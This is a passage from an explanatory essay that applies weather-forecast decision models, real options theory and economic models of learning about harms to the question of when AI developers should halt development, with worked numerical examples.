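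The second test used real forecasts for Stockholm from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts. Jewson and colleagues calibrated them on the summers of 1979 to 1988 and tested the rule on the 2,760 days of the next 30 summers. The forecasts were made 108 and 36 hours ahead, a wide gap chosen to make the benefit stand out from the noise. The full rule was again the best overall. But when Friday's price was 0.5 or 0.6 of the loss, applying the one-time rule twice did better at some values of Thursday's price. At prices of 0.3 and 0.4, the full rule's lead was larger than in the artificial data. Jewson and colleagues attribute most of these differences to the smaller sample, but say the real forecasts may not have met all their assumptions.

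Applying the one-time rule twice is similar to comparing p with the cost–loss ratio every quarter without considering what the next quarter might reveal. The Stockholm results suggest that a government could get a decent approximation this way when the full rule's inputs are unreliable. Knowing even roughly how forecasts change can help, though. *Communicating uncertainty in weather forecasts* (Messori, Jewson and Scher, 2025) gives the example of a professional who must decide whether to cancel a drive to a client because of possible flash floods. This person would benefit from knowing that, nine times out of ten, a heavy-rain forecast made one day ahead is better than one made five days ahead.

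### Preparing for hurricanes

Forecasters update a hurricane's expected track every six hours, so people have many chances to decide whether to prepare. Regnier and Harr (2006), in *A Dynamic Decision Model Applied to Hurricane Landfall*, studied when someone with property on the coast should start preparing. They assumed that the decision-maker plans for the updates still to come, whereas in the usual analysis the decision at each update is based on the current chance of a strike.

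*The Effect of Tropical Cyclone Characteristics on U.S. Landfall Probability* (Lederer, 2008) describes the model in detail. Regnier and Harr divided the Atlantic into cells measuring one degree of latitude by one degree of longitude. They used the tracks of 538 storms between 1950 and 2002 to calculate how often a storm in each cell moved to each other cell within six hours. In an area around the Caribbean, they also accounted for the storm's direction, because a turn there strongly affects where it lands.

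Preparing early enough costs 10% of the loss it prevents. After a critical point, which depends on how long the preparations take, the cost rises until it equals the full loss when the storm arrives. Backward induction then gives an expected cost for every position of the storm. At each update, the decision-maker compares the cost of preparing now with the average expected cost over the storm's possible positions six hours later.

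Regnier and Harr applied the model to Norfolk, Virginia, where a fleet commander might order ships out to sea, and to Galveston, Texas. Planning for updates reduced expected costs by 0% to 6% in Norfolk and by 0% to 8% in Galveston. The savings were largest when preparations took between 24 and 60 hours, a range in which waiting 6 to 12 hours often brought valuable information. The savings may look small because the alternative policy also responds to every new forecast, so they measure only the gain from planning for updates, which is part of the gain from receiving them.

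In 10,000 simulated storms, planning for updates reduced false alarms by about 25%, but slightly more storms struck unprepared targets. This pattern is expected if the one-time rule errs only by acting too early. The average cost fell because, in the model, the savings from fewer false alarms outweighed the added losses from unprepared strikes. An official who thinks the model understates those losses has less reason to favor planning for updates.

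An earlier conference paper, Regnier and Harr's *Assessment of the Value of Tropical Cyclone Track Forecasts*, expresses the idea as a correction to the one-time rule:

Prepare if C < pL − value of waiting.

The correction resembles Fisher and Hanemann's notional tax on developing a forest, except that it counts against taking the precaution. Nobody can recover the money spent on evacuating a city, so the prospect of learning more favors waiting to evacuate. A temporary halt to AI development is also costly, but it leaves open the later choice between resuming and staying halted. Hurricane studies therefore cannot show that the prospect of learning more favors delaying a halt.

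Even good decisions about hurricane evacuations produce many false alarms. Regnier (2008), in *Public Evacuation Decisions and Hurricane Track Uncertainty*, calculated that if officials accept no more than a 10% chance of failing to evacuate before a hurricane strikes, at least 76% of their evacuations will be unnecessary given typical evacuation times, and in some places more than 90% will be. A high rate of false alarms is therefore weak evidence that officials act too readily.

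People can reduce false alarms by preparing faster as well as by forecasting better. Regnier (2020), in *What Is Six Hours Worth?*, used National Hurricane Center forecasts from 2014 to 2018 to study decisions that officials must make 48 to 72 hours ahead, as is typical for evacuations. In some regions, each six-hour reduction in this lead time can lower the false alarm rate by more than 10%. AI developers who could halt quickly could likewise wait for better evidence before deciding.

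Millner and Heyen (2017), in *Valuing predictability*, model people who receive updated forecasts in every period and can adjust their plans, with large adjustments costing disproportionately more than small ones. They find that accuracy about the near future is often worth more than accuracy about the distant future, even when adjustment is costly and the distant future is very uncertain. But the model assumes that people can always adjust at some cost, so the result gives little reassurance to anyone who expects to lose the ability to halt.

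### An alarm that makes mistakes

Backward induction can also show how imperfect evidence affects the AI example. Suppose that between the two periods an alarm sounds in 80% of runaway cases, but also in 20% of safe ones. The other numbers remain the same: a 10% chance of a runaway state, a loss of 100 from the catastrophe, and a cost of 4 for halting in the first period and 8 in the second. The chances of the four possible combinations are:

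| | Alarm | Silence |
|---|---|---|
| Runaway state | 8% | 2% |
| No runaway state | 18% | 72% |

The calculation starts with the second period, when developers who halted in the first can still choose freely. A second halt is worthwhile if the chance of a runaway state is above 8/100, or 8%. The alarm sounds 26% of the time, and the chance of a runaway state is then 8/26, or about 31%. After silence it is 2/74, or about 2.7%. Developers should therefore stay halted after an alarm and resume after silence. About 69% of alarms are false, but staying halted after every alarm is still worthwhile because the catastrophe would be so much worse than a halt.

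Moving back to the first period, the expected cost of halting first is

4 + 0.26 × 8 + 0.02 × 100 = 8.08.

The last term comes from the 2% of cases in which the state is runaway but the alarm does not sound, so developers resume and the catastrophe follows.

If people who carry on were certain to keep the ability to halt, they would avoid the first-period cost of 4, and their expected cost would be 4.08. This is the cost of waiting in the model by Jewson and colleagues, with q = 0.26 and r = 0.027. But carrying on may remove the ability to halt. That matters in the 8% of cases where the state is runaway and the alarm sounds, because losing the ability to halt raises the loss from 8 to 100. The expected cost of carrying on and watching is therefore

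4.08 + 0.08 × h × 92 = 4.08 + 7.36h.

The two policies have equal losses when h = 4/7.36, or about 0.543, up from 0.435 with perfect evidence. At h = 0.5, halting first was better with perfect evidence, but carrying on is better with the imperfect alarm, with a loss of 7.76 against 8.08 for halting first. The quasi-option value of halting falls from 2.6 to 1.68, below the 2 needed to reverse the choice.

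Worse evidence favors carrying on, even though people often argue for a halt on the grounds that the warning signs will be unreliable. A first-period halt protects the ability to halt again, but developers use that ability only if the alarm sounds. In a fifth of runaway cases the alarm fails to sound, so developers who halted first resume and the catastrophe happens anyway. They have given up 4 to protect an ability they didn't use.

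False alarms do not affect the comparison. They cost 0.18 × 8 = 1.44 under either policy, so they cancel out. If d is the share of runaway cases that the alarm detects, halting first is better when

p × h × d > C₁/(L − C₂).

The table gives the results for alarms of different quality.

| Runaway cases detected | False alarms in safe cases | Cost of halt first | Cost of carry on and watch | Break-even h |
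|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 4.80 | 0.80 + 9.20h | 0.435 |
| 100% | 20% | 6.24 | 2.24 + 9.20h | 0.435 |
| 80% | 0% | 6.64 | 2.64 + 7.36h | 0.543 |
| 80% | 20% | 8.08 | 4.08 + 7.36h | 0.543 |
| 60% | 20% | 9.92 | 5.92 + 5.52h | 0.725 |

Fewer false alarms would reduce the losses from both policies without changing which is better. More reliable detection would also reduce both losses, with a larger reduction for halting first. Anyone arguing for an early halt should therefore explain why the evidence available during the halt would reveal a real runaway state.

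These formulas apply only when developers who carried on would follow the alarm. If h is above about 0.80, a late halt is so likely to fail in a runaway state that following the alarm is not worth the cost of false alarms. Developers who had carried on would then ignore the alarm, and their expected cost would be 10. The expected cost of halting first would still be 8.08.

The result also depends on the alarm's silence lowering the chance of a runaway state enough for developers to resume. If the initial chance were 30%, it would still be 9.7% after silence, above the 8% threshold. Developers who had halted would then stay halted whether or not the alarm sounded, so they would not resume into a catastrophe. The break-even h would be 0.145, the same as with perfect evidence at that probability, so the alarm's mistakes would no longer favor carrying on. At an initial chance of 10%, a person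 who would refuse to resume after silence is in effect proposing to halt in both periods, which costs 12.

### How AI differs from the weather

Weather forecasters know how often they are wrong. Wilks cites a record of about 12,000 American rain forecasts from half a year in 1980. With so many cases, forecasters can check whether it rains on about 30% of the days for which they forecast a 30% chance. Such probabilities were much harder to use before the records existed. In 1966, without them, Epstein took a forecast of 50% to mean that the true chance could easily be anywhere from 20% to 80%.

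Nobody has a record of past AI takeoffs to test an alarm against, so the 80% detection rate and 20% false alarm rate are assumptions. Someone who thinks the alarm is equally likely to detect 60% or 100% of runaway cases can use the average, 80%, in the formula, but no series of outcomes will show whether that average was right. In the table, halting first requires an h above 0.725 if the true detection rate is 60%, but only above 0.435 if it is 100%.

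Hurricane forecasts also improve because a storm has less time to change course as it approaches, so the last forecasts are usually the best. This may not apply to AI, since takeoff has no scheduled date and the evidence need not become clearer as takeoff gets closer.

The larger difference is that waiting could affect whether a takeoff happens, whereas a hurricane follows the same track whether or not Regnier and Harr's ships stay in port. Millner and Heyen likewise assume that people's choices do not influence what they are trying to forecast. But continuing AI development while waiting could bring on a takeoff that a halt would have delayed, and it could also change what evidence becomes available. A weather model that treats the danger as fixed would leave out these effects.

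The loss from waiting is also easier to estimate in the weather models. An event organiser can look up Friday's cancellation fee, and a fleet commander can estimate the losses from a late departure. In the AI example, if development continues into the second period of a runaway state and the alarm then sounds, the expected loss is 8 + 92h, where h is the chance that an attempted halt fails. This is 54 when h is 0.5 and 17.2 when h is 0.1, and developers have no past cases from which to estimate h.

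## Setting a trigger for halting with real options theory

AI developers can halt on any day, whereas weather models have a fixed list of decision dates. For choices of this kind, economists use real options theory, which replaces the list of dates with a trigger, a level of danger at which people should stop waiting and act. The standard model puts the trigger well above the level at which acting first becomes worthwhile. If AI development is the irreversible act, the model is a reason to postpone development, even though the high trigger can look like a reason to postpone a halt.

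### The trigger formula

*The Value of Waiting to Invest* (McDonald and Siegel, 1982) introduced the model, and Dixit and Pindyck's book made it standard. A firm can pay a cost C at any time for a project worth V, and cannot get the money back. V follows geometric Brownian motion, which means it moves continuously and its percentage changes are random, with a constant average and spread. The firm always knows the project's current value but not its future value.

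An ordinary cost-benefit analyst would invest as soon as V exceeds C. Suppose both are 100, so that investing today gains nothing. The firm could instead wait until V reaches a higher level, V*, and then gain V* − C. It has to discount that gain because V may take years to get there or never arrive. McDonald and Siegel show that a dollar received when V first reaches V* is worth (V/V*)^β dollars today, where β is a number above 1. The plan is therefore worth

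(V* − C) × (V/V*)^β.

The table gives the results when β is 2.

| Invest when V reaches | Gain at that point | Discount factor | Value today |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 150 | 50 | 0.44 | 22 |
| 200 | 100 | 0.25 | 25 |
| 300 | 200 | 0.11 | 22 |

The best plan is to wait until V is twice the cost. For any β, setting the derivative with respect to V* to zero gives the trigger

V* = C × β/(β − 1).

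The formula for β is

β = 1/2 − (r − δ)/σ² + √[((r − δ)/σ² − 1/2)² + 2r/σ²].

Here r is the interest rate and σ is the volatility, the standard deviation of V's percentage change over a year. The payout rate, δ, is the share of V that the firm gives up each year by not yet owning the project. It equals r minus V's average growth rate.

If r and δ are both 4%, V is not expected to rise or fall. With a volatility of 20%, about that of the stock market, β = 1/2 + √(1/4 + 0.08/0.04) = 2, so the multiple is 2. McDonald and Siegel's rule of thumb is that when V has no expected growth and its variance, σ², equals the interest rate, risk-neutral investors should wait until the project is worth double its cost. Waiting can be worthwhile even when V is expected to fall. If the interest rate and the variance are both 2% and V falls by 5% a year, the multiple is still about 1.2.

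### A halt as the irreversible act

To apply the formula to a halt, let C be the cost of halting, mostly forgone progress, and let V be the expected loss that the halt averts. The payout rate is the share of that expected loss that falls in each year of waiting. C is unrecoverable only if the halt is permanent, or at least very hard to lift. McDonald and Siegel note that their formula also covers scrapping a project, which a permanent halt resembles.

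In the running example, a multiple of 2 raises the probability needed to justify a permanent halt from 12% to 24%. Someone who puts the probability at 20% would halt under the one-time rule but wait under the trigger rule.

This calculation assumes that the chance to halt will last forever. McDonald and Siegel also consider projects that can become worthless without warning, for example because another innovator brings out a better product. If this happens at a hazard rate of λ a year, they add λ to the discount rate and leave V's growth rate unchanged. For a halt, λ is the rate at which people lose the ability to stop development. At 10% a year, β rises to 3.19, the multiple falls to about 1.46, and the probability threshold in the example falls from 24% to about 17.5%. At 50% a year, the multiple is about 1.21 and the threshold is about 14.5%.

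The table gives the multiple at other volatilities, with an interest rate of 4% and no expected growth in V.

| Volatility | Chance to halt never lapses | Lapses at 10% a year | Lapses at 50% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.42 | 1.21 | 1.10 |
| 20% | 2.00 | 1.46 | 1.21 |
| 40% | 3.73 | 2.09 | 1.47 |

Anyone who uses the formula with r and δ has to add λ to both. Adding 10% to the interest rate r alone would mean assuming that V grows by 10% a year, and the multiple would be about 4.2 instead of 1.46.

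These multiples reflect only the lost chance to halt. If the event that removes the chance also does damage not included in V, counting that damage lowers the trigger further. For example, if the damage would be half the cost of the halt, C, and λ is 10%, its expected present value is 0.10/0.14 × 0.5, or about 36% of C. A halt avoids this damage, so the halt's net cost is 64% of C, and the trigger is 1.46 × 0.64 = 0.94 times C. In this case developers should halt even when V is slightly below C.

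McDonald and Siegel also assume that the opportunity to invest is equally likely to lapse whatever the project is worth. But people are more likely to lose the ability to halt AI in a runaway state, which is when halting would be most valuable. This is another reason to act earlier than the table suggests.

The cost of a halt can fluctuate too, because more capable AI may increase the benefits that a halt would forgo as well as the danger. The trigger then depends on the volatility of V/C. If V and C each have a volatility of 20% and move independently, the multiple rises from 2 to about 2.6. If their correlation is 0.9, it falls to about 1.4. Someone who expects danger and benefits to grow together therefore has less reason to wait than someone who thinks one could grow without the other.

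### The bad news principle

Bernanke (1983), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment*, used the value of waiting for information to explain why business investment swings so much. His argument includes the "bad news principle". *More on Bernanke's "Bad News Principle"* (Maoz, 2004) explains that, given the current return, a firm's willingness to invest now depends only on how severe the possible bad news is. The potential good news does not matter, because a firm that waits for it and then invests will collect the same profits afterward as a firm that invested at the start.

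In an earlier working paper with the same title, Bernanke (1980) gives a rule like Graham-Tomasi's for the forest: invest only if delay costs more than the probability of regretting the investment multiplied by the expected size of the mistake. Expected profit is a poorer guide because, as Bernanke notes, a project with a small expected profit may be worth starting today while one with an arbitrarily large expected profit is worth deferring.

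The permanent halt costs 12, and without it there is a 20% chance of a catastrophe that costs 100. Next year's evidence is equally likely to put the chance at 5% or 35%, and waiting for it costs 2. If the evidence shows 5%, the halt would avert an expected loss of only 5, so halting today would have lost 12 − 5 = 7. There is a 50% chance of that result, so waiting saves 3.5 on average. This is more than the 2 that waiting costs, so it is better to wait.

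If the alarming evidence would show 65% instead of 35%, today's probability is 35%, and halting immediately is worth far more than before. Waiting is still better by the same 1.5, because anyone who waits can halt after the alarming report. If the reassuring evidence would show 10% instead of 5%, halting by mistake would lose only 2. Half of that is less than the loss from waiting, so halting today is better.

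Under the principle, the case for postponing an irreversible halt depends on the chance of bad news for the halt, which here means reassuring evidence about AI. The worst outcomes don't affect that case, but only because the example fixes the loss from waiting at 2. A worse catastrophe increases this loss if it could strike, or remove the ability to halt, before the evidence arrives. In the two-stage calculation, the loss from waiting was p × h × (L − C₂), which grows with L, the loss from the catastrophe.

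Maoz proves that the principle also holds in trigger models, at least for a firm whose profit moves up or down by one step each period. Changing the profits above the trigger does not change the trigger itself. For example, a regulation that limits high returns makes the project less valuable but leaves the trigger the same.

### Proceeding as the irreversible act

McDonald and Siegel open with a government planning a canal through Everglades National Park. Building the canal would be as irreversible as clearing a forest. The government should build it only if the benefits exceed the costs, including the lost value of the park, by a certain amount.

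If AI development takes the place of the canal, the firm's reason for waiting becomes a reason to delay development. With the same interest rate, payout rate and volatility, developers should proceed only when the expected benefits are at least twice the expected losses. If halting is the irreversible act, they should halt only when the expected losses averted are at least twice the forgone benefits. Two people who agree on every number in the formula can therefore reach opposite conclusions. If the expected benefits and losses are equal, someone who thinks a halt would be permanent should continue development for now, while someone who thinks development can't be undone should hold off.

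In 2022 the economists Wim Naudé and Thomas Gries modelled the development of artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can perform all human cognitive tasks, as an irreversible investment under uncertainty. According to *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2025), they studied the best timing for a single actor. In such a model, waiting means postponing AGI. Tan instead models competitors, whose fear of coming second reduces the value of waiting.

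*Pilot Early, Commit Late* (Tewari, 2026) applies the same approach to companies that buy AI. It treats the full installation of an AI system as the irreversible act and derives the same multiple, β/(β − 1). Even for a company interested only in profit, faster expected progress can be a reason to delay installation, because an early system may capture little of the later improvement. In one illustrative case, where the system captures 20% of the improvement, installing it now is worth −0.098, waiting is worth 0.014, and a small pilot that teaches the company how to use AI is worth 0.117. If the system captures 80%, installing it immediately is best, at 0.358.

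### Real options and AI laws

In *The Value of Waiting*, a commentary for the American Enterprise Institute, Rinehart (2025) uses real options to argue against passing AI bills. Regulators can act now or keep their authority in reserve until they know more, so any assessment of a new law should include its effect on their future flexibility as well as its immediate benefits. Rinehart thinks that when technology moves faster than the law, the best response is often to wait and see where problems arise.

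Critics may object that the risks are too high for this approach. Rinehart replies that regulators already have robust tools, including consumer protection powers, product recalls and more than 500 federal documents relevant to AI, such as regulations and standards. Rinehart would leave speculative risks to the federal government rather than to hurried state laws, and considers detection more important than prevention for existential risks.

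The existing tools are a good reason to think that waiting does little damage when the harm is something like consumer fraud, where regulators can still intervene after the first cases. They are a weaker reason in the case of a runaway takeoff, because detecting one helps only if people can still stop it, and the commentary does not estimate how long they will be able to. It also gives no evidence that AI laws are as hard to undo as a canal. Legislatures can amend or repeal a law, or give it an expiry date. The argument for waiting is strongest for rules that would force companies into expensive designs they could not later reverse.

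*Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) quotes a blunter argument for waiting, that any regulation aimed at this threat should be delayed until "regulators would enjoy greater knowledge." It contrasts this with the Rio Declaration, a 1992 statement of environmental principles, under which scientific uncertainty is no reason to postpone "cost-effective measures" against irreversible damage. The declaration does not settle the dispute, because people can disagree about whether a cost-effective measure needs benefits that just exceed its costs or benefits twice as large.

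Whether to act now or wait depends on how fast knowledge and danger grow. *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026) includes a simplified climate exercise in which a planner who waits learns more about how strongly the climate responds to carbon dioxide, but incurs a penalty for irreversible emissions in the meantime. A large enough penalty outweighs the value of waiting. Fast learning and a slowly changing climate favor waiting, while slow learning and fast-approaching tipping points favor early action. Rinehart considers only the case for waiting.

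### Uncertainty, volatility and learning

Great uncertainty about AI does not by itself justify a high multiple, though people often cite it as a reason for one. The multiple depends on volatility, which measures how much an estimate will move, and people can be very unsure about something without expecting to learn more. Suppose one expert puts the chance of a runaway state at 1% and another at 50%, and no evidence will arrive for several years. Neither estimate will move, so the volatility is zero and, with no expected growth in V, the multiple is 1. Bernanke likewise says that uncertainty does not affect the decision if it is unlikely to shrink soon.

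Learning also tends to slow down. Bernanke describes an investor whose estimate of success is the share of white marbles in an urn. The investor adds a white marble after each favorable observation and a black one after each unfavorable observation. If the urn holds one marble of each color, a single favorable observation raises the estimate from 50% to 67%. If it holds 50 of each, the same observation raises it only to 50.5%. An investor with two marbles therefore has much more reason to wait than one with 100, though both start at 50%. Volatility is constant in geometric Brownian motion, so the multiple stays the same however much evidence has arrived.

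Waiting does nothing to reduce some kinds of uncertainty. *Investments of Uncertain Cost* (Pindyck, 1992) separates changes in the price of materials, which happen whether or not a firm invests, from uncertainty about how much work a project will take, which the firm resolves only by doing the work. The trigger formula describes the first kind, which a firm can observe without investing. A list of unanswered questions about AI therefore does not justify a high multiple without evidence that waiting would answer them.

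### Unknown probabilities and sudden jumps

Investors can estimate the volatility of a stock from its daily prices, but the danger from AI has no such record. Its volatility may not be constant either. Tan argues that the range of possible outcomes will widen as AI begins to improve itself. If so, a multiple calculated from the past few years' evidence could be wrong when developers need it.

Geometric Brownian motion also has no upper limit, whereas a probability cannot exceed 100%. If a halt cost 60% of the loss it prevented, a multiple of 2 would set the trigger at a probability of 120%, so developers following the formula would never halt, even if catastrophe were certain. The formula is therefore a better approximation when the probability is small, as in the running example.

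McDonald and Siegel say that their formulas depend crucially on the assumption that V follows geometric Brownian motion. Under that assumption V never jumps, so the firm can always act at the moment V reaches the trigger. But developers who review the evidence every quarter may find that a takeoff has raised the danger from well below the trigger to far above it between reviews.

If developers can still halt after a jump in the danger and avoid the loss, then by the bad news principle the prospect of a jump, however large, is no reason to halt sooner. They should halt earlier if a jump could do damage before they react or take away their ability to halt. The hazard rate λ captures some of this risk, but it is as hard to estimate as h.

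One alternative is to set a deadline. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), a developer sets a ceiling on the hazard rate it will accept and plans a temporary pause for safety research. The pause must begin before the hazard rate exceeds the ceiling, because a later pause cannot undo the violation. It must also last long enough to keep the hazard rate below the ceiling after development resumes, and end before the developer's lead runs out. A developer who waits to halt until the danger reaches a multiple of the cost of halting could exceed the ceiling before then.

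### Choices that are not options

*What Is Not a Real Option* (Adner and Levinthal, 2004) argues that making a decision in stages does not make it an option. The holder of a stock option can "wait and see", because they cannot influence the stock's price and the market shows it clearly. A company developing a new technology has to "act and see", because its own work changes both the project's value and what the company learns. Continuing AI development while watching for takeoff is also "act and see", since the development may cause the takeoff.

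Adner and Levinthal add that staged investment limits losses only if the company will abandon a bad project. This is hard because nobody can prove that a project is bound to fail. After a missed milestone, its managers can argue that it needs more time or a different market, and their careers may depend on continuing it. Managers at one high-technology firm spoke of a "death row" of projects that the company had formally agreed to end but repeatedly allowed to continue.

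AI developers who promise to halt if the evidence becomes alarming would face the same pressures. After a serious incident, they could argue that the next version will fix the fault. Adner and Levinthal recommend setting deadlines and criteria for abandonment in advance, but warn that companies that do so may miss valuable discoveries. In *Real options and real tradeoffs* (2004), a reply to critics, they argue that this is more than a problem of implementation. An ordinary option gives access to investments that the company specified at the start, whereas exploring a technology can reveal new possibilities. A halt is easier to specify in advance than a new product, so developers could make it more like a true option by naming the measurements that would trigger it and the people who would enforce it.

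Drawing on this work, Tewari lists three conditions for a real option: a credible right to act, a limited downside and a meaningful decision later. In a runaway state, continuing development while watching for evidence may meet none of these conditions. Developers may be unable to halt, the loss may far exceed their investment, and they may find a reason to continue when alarming evidence arrives.

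In the two-stage example, being unwilling to halt has the same effect as being unable to. With perfect evidence and h = 0.3, carrying on and watching was better, with an expected cost of 3.56 against 4.8 for halting first. If developers who carry on and can still halt would do so only three-quarters of the time, the chance of a successful late halt falls from 70% to 52.5%, and the expected cost of carrying on rises to 0.8 + 9.2 × 0.475 = 5.17. Halting first is then better, provided developers who have already halted would stay halted after an alarm.

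## Whether evidence comes from waiting or from further development

In the running example, perfect evidence arrives between the two periods even if developers have halted. Some real evidence about AI also comes from learning by waiting, through the passage of time or research on existing models. Other evidence comes from learning by doing, when developers build or deploy more capable systems and see what happens.

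Suppose all the evidence comes from learning by doing. Developers who halt in the first period then learn nothing before the second, and their best plan is to stay halted, at a total cost of 12. Carrying on and watching still costs 0.8 + 9.2h, which is at most 10, when people are certain to lose the ability to halt, so carrying on is better at every h. The quasi-option value of halting is now negative unless h is 1, because the evidence is worth nothing to people who halted and up to 7.2 to people who carried on.

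A halt that produces no evidence can still be the right choice for someone who thinks a runaway state is more likely. If its probability is 20% instead of 10%, continuing development and watching has an expected loss of 1.6 + 18.4h, which exceeds the full loss of 12 from a permanent halt when h is above about 0.57. If evidence also arrived during the halt, h would only need to exceed 0.22.

Most people would expect a halt to yield some of the evidence. The table shows the results when the evidence might arrive during a halt but is certain to arrive if development continues. The probability of a runaway state is again 10%.

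| Chance that the evidence arrives during a halt | Cost of halt first | Break-even h |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 12.0 | None |
| 25% | 10.2 | None |
| 50% | 8.4 | 0.83 |
| 75% | 6.6 | 0.63 |
| 100% | 4.8 | 0.435 |

Halting first is never better if the chance is below about 28%. Two people can therefore agree about the danger and about h but still disagree about a halt, because one expects the evidence to come from waiting and the other expects it to come from further development. Economists who study AI regulation have disagreed in much the same way.

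### Learning that comes with time

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) argue for delay because waiting allows learning. Each sector of their model economy can use an old technology or a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have many harmful uses, which they call a disaster. It would then be better for sectors using it to switch back, but some can't.

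Let μ be the probability that a disaster is coming, and let λ be its hazard rate if it is. While no disaster happens, the probability changes at the rate

dμ/dt = −λμ(1 − μ).

Each quiet year makes society a little more confident. In the numerical example, μ starts at 20% and λ is 5% a year, so μ falls to about 8% after 20 quiet years and about 3% after 40.

A sector should adopt the new technology when the gain from using it now is larger than the expected loss from being unable to give it up:

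N − O > μλη × [O/(ρ − gₒ) + (δ − 1)N/(ρ − gₙ)].

Here N and O are the sector's output with the new and old technologies, gₙ and gₒ are their growth rates, and ρ is the discount rate. The chance that the sector can't switch back is η, and δ is the damage after a disaster, as a multiple of N. The bracket is the present value of what a trapped sector loses, which is all its future output from the old technology plus all future damage in excess of the new technology's output.

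Society should adopt the technology gradually, starting with the sectors where it could do the least damage. Firms left to themselves adopt it too early because they bear only part of the damage.

It can be better to adopt a technology more slowly when it grows faster. Acemoglu and Lensman set the discount rate at 4%, the old technology's growth at 2% and η at one half, and compare new technologies that start at the same quality as the old one but grow at 2.6% and 3.8% a year. After 30 quiet years, μ has fallen to about 5%. A sector where the damage would be twice the output should then switch to the slower-growing technology, because the gain is 20% of the old output and the expected loss is 18%. It should wait to adopt the faster-growing one, because the gain is 72% but the expected loss is 120%. All sectors have adopted the slower-growing technology after about 40 years, and the faster-growing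 one after almost 60.

There are two reasons for this. A more capable technology does more damage when people misuse it, so faster growth makes the damage grow faster too. And when output grows almost as fast as people discount the future, most of its value comes far in the future, so a delay of a few years loses little of it.

The result holds when the damage is larger than the output. If the damage is smaller, faster growth is a reason to adopt sooner. The model also requires the new technology to grow more slowly than the discount rate, because otherwise the future would have infinite value. With a discount rate of 4%, that excludes the growth rates people usually mean by a takeoff.

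A larger difference between this model and a halt is that, in the model, the new technology keeps improving at the same rate while sectors wait, and a disaster is just as likely to become apparent as it would be if everyone had adopted. Acemoglu and Lensman defend the second assumption by arguing that people can recognise many misuses before a technology is widespread. Their argument therefore supports delaying the use of AI while development continues. A halt to frontier development would also stop the improvement, and might prevent some of the evidence from appearing.

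### Learning that comes from use

Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, changes the assumption about learning and reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. In this model, a planner chooses how much AI to adopt in each of two periods. If AI is harmful, the chance that the planner finds out after the first period equals the share adopted, so a planner who adopts no AI learns nothing.

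Full adoption brings a benefit b in each period and, if AI is harmful, damage d, which is larger than b. Let μ be the probability that AI is harmful and v the discount factor for the second period. A planner who will never learn anything should adopt if μ is below b/d.

Suppose b is 1, d is 4, v is 0.9 and μ is 30%. The threshold without learning is 25%, so a planner who expects to learn nothing stays out and gets 0. If adoption is reversible, the planner can do better by adopting fully:

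- The first period has an expected value of 1 − 0.30 × 4 = −0.2.
- The planner then knows whether AI is harmful. There is a 70% chance that it is safe and adoption continues, which is worth 0.9 × 0.70 × 1 = 0.63 today. If it is harmful, the planner withdraws it.
- The total is 0.43, so the first-period loss is a price worth paying for the knowledge.

In general, a planner who can reverse adoption should adopt fully if

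μ < (1 + v)b/(d + vb),

which is 39% with these numbers. Above that, the planner should not adopt at all.

Now suppose the planner can't reverse adoption. Adopting fully at μ = 30% is worth −0.2 in the first period and 0.9 × −0.2 in the second, or −0.38 in total, because the planner can't act on what it learns. Adopting partially limits the loss and may still reveal the harm, after which the planner would adopt no further. But even the best share, 38%, has an expected value of about −0.07, so the planner should stay out.

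With irreversible adoption, full adoption is best only if μ is below b/(d + v(d − b)), or 15%. Between 15% and about 29%, the planner should adopt the share

[b − μd + vμ(d − b)]/[2vμ(d − b)]

and expand later if no harm appears. Above about 29%, the best share is zero. These thresholds correct slips in the algebra of the 2024 draft, whose formulas would give 61% for the reversible case and 33% for the upper limit of the irreversible one.

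| Probability that AI is harmful | First-period adoption without learning | With learning, reversible | With learning, irreversible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 20% | 100% | 100% | 69% |
| 27% | 0% | 100% | 45% |
| 30% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| 45% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

When adoption is irreversible, the prospect of learning leads an optimist to adopt less and a mild pessimist to adopt more. At 20% the planner holds back about a third of adoption to see what happens, while at 27% the planner adopts 45% to find out whether the pessimism is justified.

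Gans calls learning by waiting "lab learning". Suppose that at μ = 30% a laboratory could establish within one period whether AI is harmful. Waiting would then be worth 0.63, because the planner would get the knowledge without the first-period loss. Adopting at once would be worth only 0.43, even if adoption were reversible. Waiting is now the better choice, although the benefit, the damage and the probability are the same as before.

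Gans thinks laboratory tests will miss many harms because those harms depend on how people respond. A new social media algorithm may look harmless in a short trial and still change behavior once millions of people use it. AI may discourage students by making it harder to assess them, but it may also give them new ways to learn. The net effect is hard to measure in a laboratory. Laboratory tests are more informative when a system works the same way in the real world as in the test.

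Economic Policy's *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, a summary of Gans's argument, concludes that if people can't learn about the harms during a pause, the only option is to push forward, unless they are really worried. Likewise, in the running example, if halting development also stops new evidence, continuing is better when the chance of a runaway state is 10%, but a permanent halt can be better when it is 20%.

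### Speed limits

Both time and further development produce evidence. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) models both. In each period, a company decides how far to scale up a technology that is either beneficial or dangerous, and it can't scale back down. The company and a regulator both learn more as the scale increases and as time passes, and the company may know things the regulator doesn't. The two kinds of learning can interact, for instance when a side effect of a large system becomes visible only after a few years.

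The company wants to expand more than society would like, because it captures an outsized share of the gains or bears too little of the harm. The regulator could tax it, cap the final scale or do something more complicated. Koh and Sanguanmoo argue for an adaptive speed limit, which caps how far the technology may scale in each period. The company pays nothing below the cap and is never allowed to exceed it. The regulator sets the cap at the scale it would choose if it ran the technology itself, and adjusts the cap as evidence arrives.

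Their first theorem shows that when a regulator doesn't know what the company has learned, or exactly what it wants, no policy in the model guarantees a better result than the speed limit. If the company knows nothing extra, the regulator can't improve on choosing the path itself, and the speed limit produces that path. If the company knows more, it may choose to stay below the limit. Since the company is keener to expand than society is, anything that persuades it to hold back would also justify holding back for society's sake.

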